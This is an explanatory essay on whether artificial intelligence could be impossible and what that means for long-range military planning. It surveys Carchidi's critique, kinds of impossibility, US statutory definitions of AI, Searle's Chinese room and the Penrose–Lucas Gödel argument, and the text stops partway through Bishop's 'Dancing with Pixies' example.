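# Could artificial intelligence be impossible, and what would that mean for military planning?

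## The assumption behind military plans for artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) commonly means the reproduction of human or animal intelligence by machines. That excludes software that only automates a task, such as a payroll program or an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set height, although people often call this AI too. The difference matters to armed forces because many of them plan to give machines work that has so far needed a person's eyes and judgement, such as flying combat aircraft or searching for submarines. Some philosophers, mathematicians and strategists doubt that machines will ever do all of this work. If they are right, some of defence ministries' current plans will fail however much money is spent on them.

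Vincent Carchidi, who studies emerging technology and defence at the Middle East Institute, argued in *Should Strategists Worry About the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence?* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2023) that strategists tacitly assume that AI is possible. They suppose that computers can reproduce in silicon what brains do in living tissue. In his view, strategists should find hidden premises as part of their job, but they have not examined this one, and so they rely on a philosophy of AI that they have never studied. He does not claim to have proved them wrong.

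### The chain of reasoning

Carchidi reconstructs much of the strategic interest in AI as a chain of three links:

1. Machines can reproduce biological intelligence, and the ceiling on what they can reach is about as high as the ceiling for living organisms, or higher.
2. With that intelligence come capabilities that only living organisms used to have.
3. Those capabilities justify a new force structure (the number and type of units, people and equipment that a military plans to have), new doctrine on how to fight, and new aims for national policy.

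An air force might expect uncrewed fighters to fly beside crewed ones at first, and later without them. A fighter pilot spots another aircraft against cloud, guesses what its pilot intends, and copes with events the briefing didn't cover. Such an air force expects a machine to do these things because it expects machines in general to acquire the kind of intelligence that lets pilots do them. It therefore orders aircraft without cockpits, trains fewer pilots and changes its tactics to match.

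If the first link fails, the air force still has its software, which may well improve, but it loses its reason to expect the other abilities. A trainee pilot's progress at recognising aircraft is some evidence of progress towards judging intentions, because one mind is learning both. If engineers are instead building a separate workaround for each task, success at one task is poor evidence of success at the next, and the air force needs separate evidence for each ability. The third link then fails too, because the air force has sized its squadrons for abilities it no longer has grounds to expect.

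A machine might do a pilot's work without reproducing a pilot's intelligence, just as aeroplanes fly without reproducing birds. If machines cannot reproduce human intelligence, planners lose one reason to believe that machines can do military work, but the belief could still be true. Carchidi therefore needs a further premise, that engineering workarounds will stay too unreliable in real conditions to support strategists' plans. He takes it mainly from the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, who holds that computation can never produce understanding. Even if machines can reproduce human intelligence in principle, that is not enough for a planner, because the capability may arrive decades late or cost more than the pilots it replaces.

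### Why the first link looks safe

Carchidi traces the assumption to a comparison between brains and artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A human brain contains billions of neurons that send signals to one another through trillions of connections. Arithmetic can describe the outcome of that signalling, and over time this encouraged the idea that a computer doing the arithmetic could do the same work as the neurons.

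An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. In one common version, f leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative sum into zero. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b at zero, the sum is 1.1, and the neuron passes 1.1 on. If the second weight becomes −4, the sum falls to −0.4 and the neuron passes on zero. (Carchidi describes a connection with a negative weight as a weak one. More exactly, a negative weight pushes the receiving neuron's output down, and the size of the number determines how hard it pushes.)

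Engineers arrange these neurons in layers. In a network that recognises vehicles in photographs, the input layer holds the brightness of each point in the picture, the "hidden" layers in the middle transform those numbers in turn, and the output layer gives a score to each possible label, such as "tank" or "lorry". A "deep" network has many hidden layers.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out more or less random and so produce more or less random answers. The training program feeds in a picture whose correct label it already has, measures how far the output is from that label, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error. It adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that helps, then goes on to the next picture. After enough repetitions, the network labels most pictures correctly, including new ones that resemble the training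 set. No engineer writes down what a tank looks like. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained in much the same way, but each example is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the word or word fragment that comes next.

Carchidi attributes this method's great success as much to the growth in computing power as to the amount and quality of data. His main worry comes from the same method. The weights come from the training examples, and he thinks the resulting systems are confined to those examples, with no grasp of the world behind them. He cites image recognisers and a Go program that people defeated with simple tricks. The comparison with the brain supports less than enthusiasts conclude from it. Even if arithmetic can describe the signals between neurons, it does not follow that a computer doing that arithmetic has whatever the brain has,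 and Bishop rejects that inference.

### Why "narrow" AI is no refuge

A planner may reply that doubts about the possibility of AI do not concern the armed forces, because they do not need a machine that thinks like a person. This reply relies on a common division of AI into three kinds. Narrow AI is competent at a limited range of tasks, such as finding ships in satellite images. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human ability across most cognitive tasks, including new ones. Superintelligence would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On this view, the doubts apply only to AGI and superintelligence, which are speculative, because narrow AI already exists.

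Carchidi calls this an evasion. Strategists have watched today's narrow systems improve and expect them to go on improving, in more and more domains, until they are dependable enough to justify medium- and long-term plans. That expectation is a claim about how far the technology can develop. If Bishop is right, narrow systems fail because they lack understanding, which no amount of engineering can give them. Target recognition, autonomous vehicles and the teaming of people with machines would still improve, but they would remain liable to stupid and sometimes catastrophic errors. The systems would also never carry knowledge freely from one domain to another, which would rule out visions of "hyperwar", in which machines fight across land, sea, air and cyberspace faster than people can follow. Carchidi says such strategists may be working towards a "partial impossibility".

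A more practical version of the planner's reply is that armies can gain a great deal from a new technology by reorganising themselves to use it. On this view, the advantage comes from clever engineering and quick adoption, whether or not the product counts as intelligent. Carchidi accepts that Bishop's argument allows for such gains, but he denies that reorganisation can raise a technical limit. A ministry that buys software faster will reach that limit sooner, and its long-range plans may well require capabilities beyond it.

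The charge of evasion is fair against some plans and weak against others. A navy that uses software to sort maintenance requests, with a clerk checking the results, relies only on what the software can already do. But a navy that plans to send ships to sea without crews in 2040 needs a level of reliability it has not yet seen, and calling the system "narrow" does not change that. Carchidi says that AI systems will always be prone to serious mistakes and that the only open question is how likely those mistakes are, a concession that matters more than he allows. Human crews also make catastrophic mistakes, and commanders employ them anyway because the mistakes are rare enough and of a kind they know how to guard against. Testing can settle much of a dispute about how often a machine fails and in what way, while a proof that machines lack understanding would not by itself establish whether a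 given system is good enough.

Carchidi is agnostic on Bishop's argument. He notes that one of its main supports, the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", is among the most divisive problems in twentieth-century philosophy, and he does not try to resolve it. He also allows that the setbacks of AI research may mean only that reproducing intelligence is possible but extremely difficult. For reasons separate from Bishop's, he thinks machines will probably never replicate certain aspects of human behaviour, including the creative use of language, but he does not extend this claim to intelligence as a whole. His limited claim can be as damaging to a military plan as the broader one, because if the plan depends on a particular human ability that machines cannot have, it makes little difference that they can have all the others.

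He also warns strategists against thinking they can settle for themselves whether artificial intelligence is possible, since the philosophical work on that question goes back centuries, though they still have to plan without an answer.

### Assumptions in military planning

In US joint planning doctrine, an assumption is something planners accept as true without proof because they cannot continue planning otherwise. The staff writes it down and tries to replace it with fact as information comes in. If it turns out to be false, the staff revises the plan or switches to an alternative prepared for that case. When an assumption is left unstated, nobody is assigned to check it or has prepared for it to be false.

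Assumptions differ greatly in how much depends on them. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a fatal oversight* describes two false assumptions from the American-led invasion of Iraq. Planners assumed that a force of Iraqi expatriates would help provide security. It did not, but this hardly mattered because the force had fewer than 1,000 members. Planners also assumed that Iraqi officials and police would stay at their posts. When they did not, the coalition had nobody to do hundreds of thousands of essential jobs. The second assumption was what planners call load-bearing, meaning that its failure would force a significant change in the plan. Plans also differ in how much they depend on AI being possible. The assumption matters little for the navy with its maintenance software, but the whole design of a fleet without crews may depend on it.

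Errors in an operational plan come to light within weeks or months, but force planning, which decides what ships, aircraft and units a country will own, looks much further ahead. *Long-term defence planning* (Håkenstad and Larsen, 2012) compared the practice of seven European countries, using as a rough guide a NATO handbook that puts the usual span at ten to thirty years ahead. Some of the countries did not make concrete plans even ten years ahead, and in most of the seven the political documents had shorter or vaguer horizons than the military plans. A government may therefore approve a document that covers only the first few years of a much longer commitment.

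The long span has two causes, the first of which is the time it takes to produce a military capability. *A constant eye on the future*, a piece on European capability planning by Hall, Black and colleagues, notes that a capability can take decades to research, develop, buy and bring into service, while new threats can appear with little warning. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2026 that the average time for a major weapon programme to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. The Department of Defense has a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, intended to take five years, but GAO found that some programmes had entered it with technologies that needed longer to develop. Optimism about immature technology is therefore already a problem in ordinary weapons buying, apart from AI.

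The second cause is that forces keep equipment for a long time. An article on Canadian defence procurement in Policy Options, a public policy magazine, notes that defence systems have very long service lives and that planners must make many assumptions over two decades or more. NATO plans on a similar timescale. According to Lapsley and Vandier, in *Why NATO’s Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, NATO members adopt capability targets that will shape national policy for the next two decades. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that prepares the alliance's future forces, counts 7 to 19 years ahead as the medium term. New Zealand's 2025 plan covers 15 years. The Ministry of Defence's *Capability planning* page explains that the plan concentrates on critical investments in the first four years and gives only indicative ones up to 2040, so that the country can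 change course.

Given these figures, planners cannot wait for philosophers to settle whether artificial intelligence is possible. An American programme that starts in 2026 and keeps to the average schedule will deliver its first capability in about 2038. If the aircraft then serves for thirty years, it will still be flying in the late 2060s. Planners who leave out the cockpit now are relying on a prediction of what machines will be able to do throughout that period, and adding a cockpit later would require something close to a new design.

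AI changes much faster than military programmes do. Carchidi wrote when GPT-4 was new. In the three years since then, a quarter of the average American programme's schedule, AI systems have become able to do work in programming and mathematics that the models of 2023 could not do. His question therefore has to be asked again about current systems, which he had no chance to examine.

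## What "impossible" can mean

People who call artificial intelligence impossible may be making any of at least six claims. A planner who treats them all alike will worry about the wrong ones, because some rest on a proof that no amount of engineering could overturn, while others describe only what engineers could build in a particular year.

### Six claims under one word

Something is logically or mathematically impossible if its description contradicts itself or an established theorem. A largest prime number is one example. If there were one, we could multiply all the primes up to it and add one. Dividing the result by any of those primes would leave a remainder of one, so its prime factors would all have to be larger than the supposed largest prime.

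A thing is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature. A perpetual-motion machine that drove a generator forever without fuel would violate the conservation of energy, because it would put out more energy than it took in. Philosophers group logical and physical impossibility together as impossibility in principle, which no amount of time or money can overcome.

An intractable problem has a solution that a computer could find in theory, but the time or memory required grows too fast with the size of the problem. For example, a haulier might want the shortest route through a set of depots. Ten depots can be visited in about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check in moments. Twenty-five depots allow about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders, and a computer checking a billion a second would need almost 500 million years. Cleverer methods are much faster, but the time needed by every known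 method still grows explosively in the hardest cases. This hardly affects hauliers, because a route slightly longer than the shortest is easy to find and good enough for them.

In other cases, a computer could run the right model, but nobody can obtain it. Physicists know the equations for moving air, but nobody can forecast the exact weather over Oslo at noon a year from today, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a claim of this kind about AI. They accept that the brain is a physical system, but they deny that anyone can get the equations and the starting conditions needed to model it, which for an exact simulation would include the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. They do not say that the brain's workings would be uncomputable if we knew them. They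 call AGI "mathematically impossible", but they offer no theorem that such models are unobtainable, so their claim is a judgement about the limits of science. They also accept that partial models exist, just as a forecaster can say that next July will be warmer than January without being able to predict its weather by the hour.

Something is out of reach of present methods if no existing method can produce it but nothing known rules it out. In 1880 nobody could build an aeroplane that carried a pilot on a useful flight, because steam engines were too heavy for the power they produced. Light petrol engines removed that obstacle within a generation.

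Finally, people may be able to achieve something, but never cheaply, soon or reliably enough for it to be useful. Physicists have used a particle accelerator to turn tiny amounts of bismuth into gold, but they spent far more than the gold was worth. A machine that arrives ten years after the ships it was supposed to steer might as well be impossible for the purpose of planning those ships.

### What the theorems about AI rule out

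Mathematicians have proved many impossibility theorems that bear on AI, and a reader might take their number as support for the sceptics. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty results, though they mark several as unproven or not rigorous. They sort them by mechanism into five groups:

- Deduction: no formal procedure can settle every question of a certain kind. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.
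- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten cannot work out which two they are.
- Induction: a finite set of examples fits many different rules. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well.
- Trade-offs: several desirable properties cannot all hold at once. Kenneth Arrow proved this for voting systems that have to meet a short list of reasonable conditions.
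- Intractability: the resources run out before the solution arrives.

None of these shows that AI cannot exist. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour and ask what people could then prove or guarantee about it. They conclude, among other things, that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. That matters mainly to a ministry that requires systems to be certified as perfectly safe.

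The theorems also tend to rule out only methods that work in general or for every case. Despite Turing's result, programmers can prove that a particular program stops, and they often do. Real problems are not a random draw from all possible problems, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some learning methods do beat others once a problem has more structure.

### What machines supposedly lack

Sceptics also disagree about what machines cannot have. Consciousness is felt experience, such as the feeling of pain. Understanding is a grasp of what symbols or situations mean. Human-like cognition is thinking that works the way human thinking does. These three concern what goes on inside a system. General competence is the breadth of ability that defines AGI, and reliability in one hard task means getting that task right at a stated rate under stated conditions. Testers can observe these two from outside,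 at least partly.

The table sorts the main sceptics by the kind of impossibility they claim and by what they deny to machines. Searle and Bishop deny that running a program amounts to understanding, and the physicist Roger Penrose uses a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that human mathematical insight exceeds any program. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, although *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) objects that their proof allows the data to follow any distribution. Carchidi's article in Military Strategy Magazine also cites Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, who are sceptical only of present methods and think current systems need to be able to reason about causes.

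| Kind of impossibility | Who claims it | What machines supposedly lack | Does the claim itself rule out a behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic or mathematics | Searle, Bishop | Understanding | No |
| Logic or mathematics | Penrose | Human mathematical insight | Yes, some mathematical reasoning |
| Physics | None of these sceptics | – | – |
| Intractability | Van Rooij and colleagues | Human-like cognition learned from data | Yes, if engineers rely on learning |
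| Unobtainable model | Landgrebe and Smith | General competence | Yes, in open-ended settings |
| Present methods | Pearl and Mackenzie | Reasoning about causes | Yes, until methods change |
| Cost, date or reliability | Carchidi, as a possibility | Reliability in real conditions | Yes |

The physics row is empty because brains are physical objects that produce intelligence, so no law of nature forbids intelligence in matter. Penrose comes closest to arguing otherwise. He thinks that brains exploit physical processes that no computer can reproduce, but even if he is right, some other kind of machine could still be intelligent.

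Much of the confusion in this debate comes from people arguing for one row and drawing conclusions from another. Bishop argues that because AI lacks understanding, it will keep making gross errors. That follows only if nothing can do the tasks in question dependably without understanding them, which could be true of one task and false of another.

### What the law calls artificial intelligence

American law uses the term much more loosely than the philosophers do. Nearly all academic studies admit that the field has no agreed definition of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), but the Pentagon needs one in order to assign budgets and responsibilities. Congress supplied it in section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. As Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* sets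 out, the term "includes" five things:

1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data;
2. a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
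4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals.

A system needs to meet only one of these descriptions. A spam filter that learns from the messages its users delete meets the second half of item 1, and item 3 mentions neural networks. No impossibility result can rule out systems that meet those parts of the definition, because such systems already exist. An impossibility result would not affect the wording about design either, because that wording depends on what the makers intended, so a robot designed to act like a human counts even if it does so badly.

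An impossibility result could affect only the parts that describe an achievement. Item 2 covers tasks "requiring" human-like cognition. On the ordinary reading, these are tasks for which people use their cognition, so translation software qualifies. A sceptic who read "requiring" strictly could object that translation never required such cognition, because machines translate without it. The first half of item 1 is more exposed, because a system that works unsupervised in unpredictable circumstances would have to cope with open-ended change, which Landgrebe and Smith deny machines can do. But the statute doesn't specify how unpredictable the circumstances must be or how often the system must succeed, so a patrol drone that copes with gusts of wind arguably qualifies today.

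Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, who wrote the Aspen Digital entry, warns that the definition is so broad that it could cover ordinary automation and rule-based software. He says this invites "AI washing", in which people relabel conventional products as AI to win money or prestige. Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0 era requirements* (2025) reports that a White House memo for civilian agencies adopted the same definition and added that no system is too simple to qualify. Under this definition, a general can truthfully tell Congress that the armed forces already use AI, but that is not evidence that machines can reproduce biological intelligence, which is the first step in the reasoning Carchidi describes.

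In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The requirement is in section 1535 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must also study adversaries' work on such systems, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. The section takes its definition of AI from section 238(g), but as Lawfare notes, it doesn't define AGI. A separate bill for such a committee did. According to ModernAction, which summarises legislation, that bill's definition covers any system with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. It doesn't specify which tasks count or who decides that a system has matched people at them.

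### Is AGI defined well enough to be impossible?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint from January, argues that such gaps make the usual claims about AGI meaningless. In his view, nobody can say whether a system is an AGI until they have fixed four things: the set of tasks, how often each task comes up, the measure of performance, and the budget of computing power, time and other resources. He then lists nine conditions that an AGI must meet relative to those choices, including breadth, the ability to adapt, and robustness. The condition for breadth reads:

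P( Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a task drawn at random according to how often each task comes up, A is the system and B is its budget. Π is the system's score on the task, θ is the pass mark and δ is the largest share of tasks the user will tolerate the system failing. The system must reach the pass mark on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks it will meet.

An uncrewed patrol boat might fail every patrol on which an enemy jams its satellite navigation and complete all the others. The navy tolerates failure on 5% of patrols. In peacetime, jamming affects 2% of patrols, so the boat stays within that limit. In a war where jamming affects 30% of patrols, the same boat with the same software exceeds it. Majumdar proves that, in general, whether a system meets the conditions can depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the system.

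Some of his stronger conclusions go beyond his proofs. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can stop a system from counting as an AGI, but the change has to be large enough to push the failure rate above what the user tolerates. Jamming would have to rise from 2% to more than 5% of patrols before the boat failed, and a boat with more margin could withstand a bigger change. His proof that robustness can never be universal works only if the user tolerates no failures. He also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. But that theorem concerns programs with no limit on their running time, and his systems must work within a fixed budget, so an examiner can run one on a finite set of tasks and count the failures.

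Majumdar's definition of AGI poses a small problem for both believers and sceptics. A company that announces AGI based on test scores makes no definite claim unless it specifies the mix of tasks those scores represent. The claim that AGI is impossible is just as indefinite without those details, so Landgrebe and Smith, who say that no machine will ever achieve it, should provide them too. Majumdar says explicitly that he is not arguing against progress in AI. On his definition, a system could count as an AGI for a particular set of tasks and budget, and he points out that people are not general in any formal sense either.

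He goes too far in calling forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors". A forecaster can name the tasks and the pass mark, then give a date. Many words in regular use lack exact boundaries. Harbour inspectors can use "seaworthy", for example, because they specify the ship and the sea. Military requirements have to be specific in the same way, so a planner can largely do without the word "AGI".

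### The planner's test

When a planner meets an argument that AI is impossible, the useful question is whether that kind of impossibility rules out a behaviour the plan relies on. To answer it, the planner first has to describe the behaviour roughly as Majumdar does, by specifying the tasks, their expected mix, the pass mark and the budget, and then add a date.

Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed vehicle that finds 95% of the mines in a surveyed strait by 2035. The plan doesn't require the vehicle to understand what a mine is, though Searle may be right that it never will. The vehicle also doesn't need to have learned the whole range of human behaviour, so it could work even if van Rooij's theorem is sound. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would matter if the enemy kept inventing new mines faster than the navy could collect examples of them. The plan is most likely to fail for the reasons given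 in the most modest of the six claims, that the vehicle will come too late, cost too much or miss too many mines, and the navy can investigate that with trials.

The answer also depends on human supervision. Landgrebe and Smith call language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering, provided that people review the output carefully. So even these sceptics accept the kind of ability a headquarters relies on when it uses a model to draft supply orders for an officer to check. But they say no machine will ever manage the behaviour a navy would need from a submarine that spends months out of contact and decides for itself whether an unfamiliar vessel is hostile.

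## Whether computation can produce understanding

Carchidi's doubts about military AI rest largely on J. Mark Bishop's *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021). Bishop wrote the paper partly in answer to Judea Pearl, who proposes to fix the mistakes AI systems make by giving them a model of cause and effect. They could then work out what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened if events had gone differently. Bishop replies that this would not help, because the systems would still only be computing.

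Mark Bishop supports his claim that computation cannot produce understanding with three arguments: John Searle's Chinese room, the argument that John Lucas and Roger Penrose drew from Gödel's theorem, and his own "Dancing with Pixies", which concerns felt experience, such as the look of the colour red. All three apply to every possible program, so if they are sound, better engineering will not remove the limits they describe. Military planners most need to know whether the arguments also support his prediction that AI will keep making gross errors.

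### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands the story, which he called "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

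Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols which, unknown to him, are background information, a story, and questions about the story. They also give him rules in English that identify the symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand back. The symbols he hands back are answers to the questions, and the rules are the program. Eventually his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but those are the only stories he understands. With the Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that the computer does not understand Chinese either.

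Bishop sets out the argument that the room supports in four lines:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Rules for handling symbols by their shape do not give the symbols a meaning.
2. Programs are formal. They work on symbols by shape alone.
3. Minds have content. A person's thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers.
4. Therefore programs are not minds.

The room is there to support the first line, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

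The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the entire system but still understands no Chinese, and Searle thinks there is nothing else in the system that could. He adds that if taking things in, processing them and giving things out were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

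The computer scientist John McCarthy was not persuaded by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the man Mr Hyde and the process in his head Dr Jekyll. He wrote that everyone agrees Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding hold. His later *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) points out that a man who has memorised the rules is running an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions, as computers do all the time. An interpreter can run a chess program without containing any chess, so what is true of the interpreter need not be true of the program it runs.

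Searle replies that the Chinese process has no means of understanding. The English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the process contains only the information that one squiggle follows another. Searle accuses his critics of assuming what they need to prove, and he is partly right, because their main evidence that the system understands is that it gives the right answers. But he has not proved that the system doesn't understand. His example shows that a person can follow rules to produce correct answers that he doesn't understand. Whether anything else in the room understands depends on what understanding consists of.

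Bishop tries to strengthen Searle's side with the example of a joke. The man in the room may return a suitable reply to a joke told in Chinese, but he will find it funny only when he hears it in English. Bishop concludes that real understanding has a felt component, which the man lacks in the Chinese case. This ties understanding closely to consciousness. On this account, the man's reply to the Chinese joke is still as good as a native speaker's.

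According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. McCarthy's objection applies here too, because any understanding may belong to something other than the man.

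Another reply directly concerns the comparison between brains and neural networks that leads strategists to think AI is possible. In this reply, a program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, whose connections correspond to synapses, and has the man open and close valves according to instructions. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thinks neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the physical powers that produce understanding.

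Searle says that people are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system enough like ours would think too. He leaves it to experiment whether some other chemistry could do the same, just as experiment would have to show whether something other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. He denies only that running a program is enough. That objection would still apply to the systems a defence ministry plans to buy, because they run programs on digital computers.

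### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical statement the system cannot prove. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements, so a computer could apply the rules. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the unprovable statement is true. Since the machine cannot prove it, he concluded that the mathematician is not a machine. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

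His version concerns computations that never stop. Suppose a program searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. It will run forever, and a mathematician can tell this without running it, because even numbers always add up to an even number. Now number all the computations that take one whole number n as input, and call them C₀(n), C₁(n), C₂(n) and so on. Let A be a procedure that contains every method human mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given p and n, A stops if it has established that Cₚ(n) never stops, and it is never wrong. The argument, as Bishop presents it, then runs as follows, with some steps combined:

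1. If A(p, n) stops, then Cₚ(n) never stops.
2. Use the same number for p and n. If A(n, n) stops, then Cₙ(n) never stops.
3. A(n, n) is itself a computation on one number, so it must be somewhere in the list. Say it is number k. Then A(n, n) = Cₖ(n).
4. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) = Cₖ(k).
5. By step 2, if A(k, k) stops, then Cₖ(k) never stops. But these are the same computation, so if it stopped, it would never stop. That is a contradiction, and therefore it never stops.
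6. We now know that Cₖ(k) never stops. A cannot establish this, because to do so A(k, k) would have to stop.

Procedure A was supposed to contain all our methods, yet we have apparently established something that A cannot establish. Penrose concludes that no such procedure captures human mathematical understanding.

The argument's weak point is the condition that A is never wrong. The steps prove that *if* A is reliable, Cₖ(k) never stops. To conclude that Cₖ(k) never stops, the mathematician must also know that A is reliable. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a formal system can prove the conditional statement too, but cannot prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's reasoning is really a program as complex as the brain, she has no obvious way to check that program either. Like the machine, she can then prove the conditional statement but cannot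 remove its condition.

Paul Benacerraf had raised a related objection in 1967. He argued that even if the mathematics is right, each of us could be a machine but be unable to know which one. In *Satan stultified* (2003), a reply first published in 1968, Lucas accepts Benacerraf's point that the argument, unlike Gödel's own result, needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

Penrose thinks a mathematician could check the system by looking at its axioms and rules one at a time. He argues that we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers objects that a simulated brain need not look like a list of axioms. It might take in a statement, run billions of steps and output "yes" or "no". A mathematical result guarantees that an equivalent set of axioms and rules exists, but those rules might be as complicated as the original program and no easier to check.

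Penrose has a further argument, which Chalmers takes more seriously. Suppose I know that some system F captures my reasoning. I also know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only true things. So I know that F is sound, and that it stays sound when I add the true statement "I am F". I can therefore see that the Gödel statement for this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system now describes me, and by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that statement. Penrose attributes the contradiction to the assumption that I am F.

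Chalmers blames Penrose's assumption that we know we are sound. He considers a statement G that amounts to "I do not believe G". Anyone who believed G would fall into a contradiction, because they could see that they believed it. A reasoner who is certain of being consistent can therefore conclude that they do not believe G. That makes G true, so they come to believe it and become inconsistent. This reasoning doesn't depend on the reasoner being a computer, so it would apply equally to a mind that was not a program. If Chalmers is right, Penrose has found a limit on self-knowledge that people share with machines.

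A blunter reply is that human reasoning is inconsistent, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. The Wikipedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* attributes a version of this to LaForte, who thinks human brains very probably run inconsistent algorithms. Mathematicians make mistakes, though Penrose can say that they find and correct them. Chalmers avoids this reply because it grants Penrose too much. It would mean that people owe some of their mathematical ability to unsound reasoning, which he finds implausible.

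Logicians have mostly rejected the argument. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, argues that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is not mechanical, and claims to prove that the arithmetic Lucas needs is inconsistent. Bishop does not address the merits and instead quotes the philosopher John Burgess, who observed that logicians do not all agree on where the fallacy is. This is weak support for the argument, because Chalmers's objection is enough to block the conclusion even if other logicians would object somewhere else.

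Of Bishop's three arguments, this is the only one that would limit what a machine can *do*. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Shadows of the Mind*, it implies that computers would never pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The limit in the proof itself is much narrower and would not affect a task such as a patrol. For each procedure A, it concerns a statement that a certain computation built out of A never stops. Engineers who trust A could add that statement to the program, but the larger program would then have a different gap.

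Gödel's theorem also does not prevent a computer from passing any finite test. A finite list of questions has a finite list of correct answers, which a computer could store in principle. The list might be far too long to store in practice, but that limit does not come from Gödel's theorem. For much the same reason, recent progress by AI systems in mathematics does not refute Penrose, who could still say that their successes fall within what is computable. Penrose suspects that something non-computational lies behind human understanding in general. If he is right, the consequences could reach well beyond mathematics, but the steps above do not show that he is.

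### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop's own argument is a reduction to absurdity. He supposes that running some program produces felt experience and tries to show that a rock would then have the same experience. He finds this absurd, so he concludes that no program produces felt experience.

He starts from an example of Alan Turing's, a machine with a single arm that moves between three positions, A, B and C. The arm moves on by one position at each tick of a clock, and after C it returns to A. A separate counter, like the mileage counter in a car, can be set to advance by one at each tick too. A list that pairs each counter reading with the arm's position at that tick then gives the position of the arm for any reading.

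Turing also described a brake. If the brake is on at a tick, the arm stays where it is. The machine now has many possible histories, depending on when someone applies the brake, and their number grows very quickly with time. But anyone who knows in advance when the brake will be on needs only one of them. With the brake on for the first tick and off afterwards, Bishop simply uses a different list:

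| Counter reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, brake always off | A | B | C | A | B | C |
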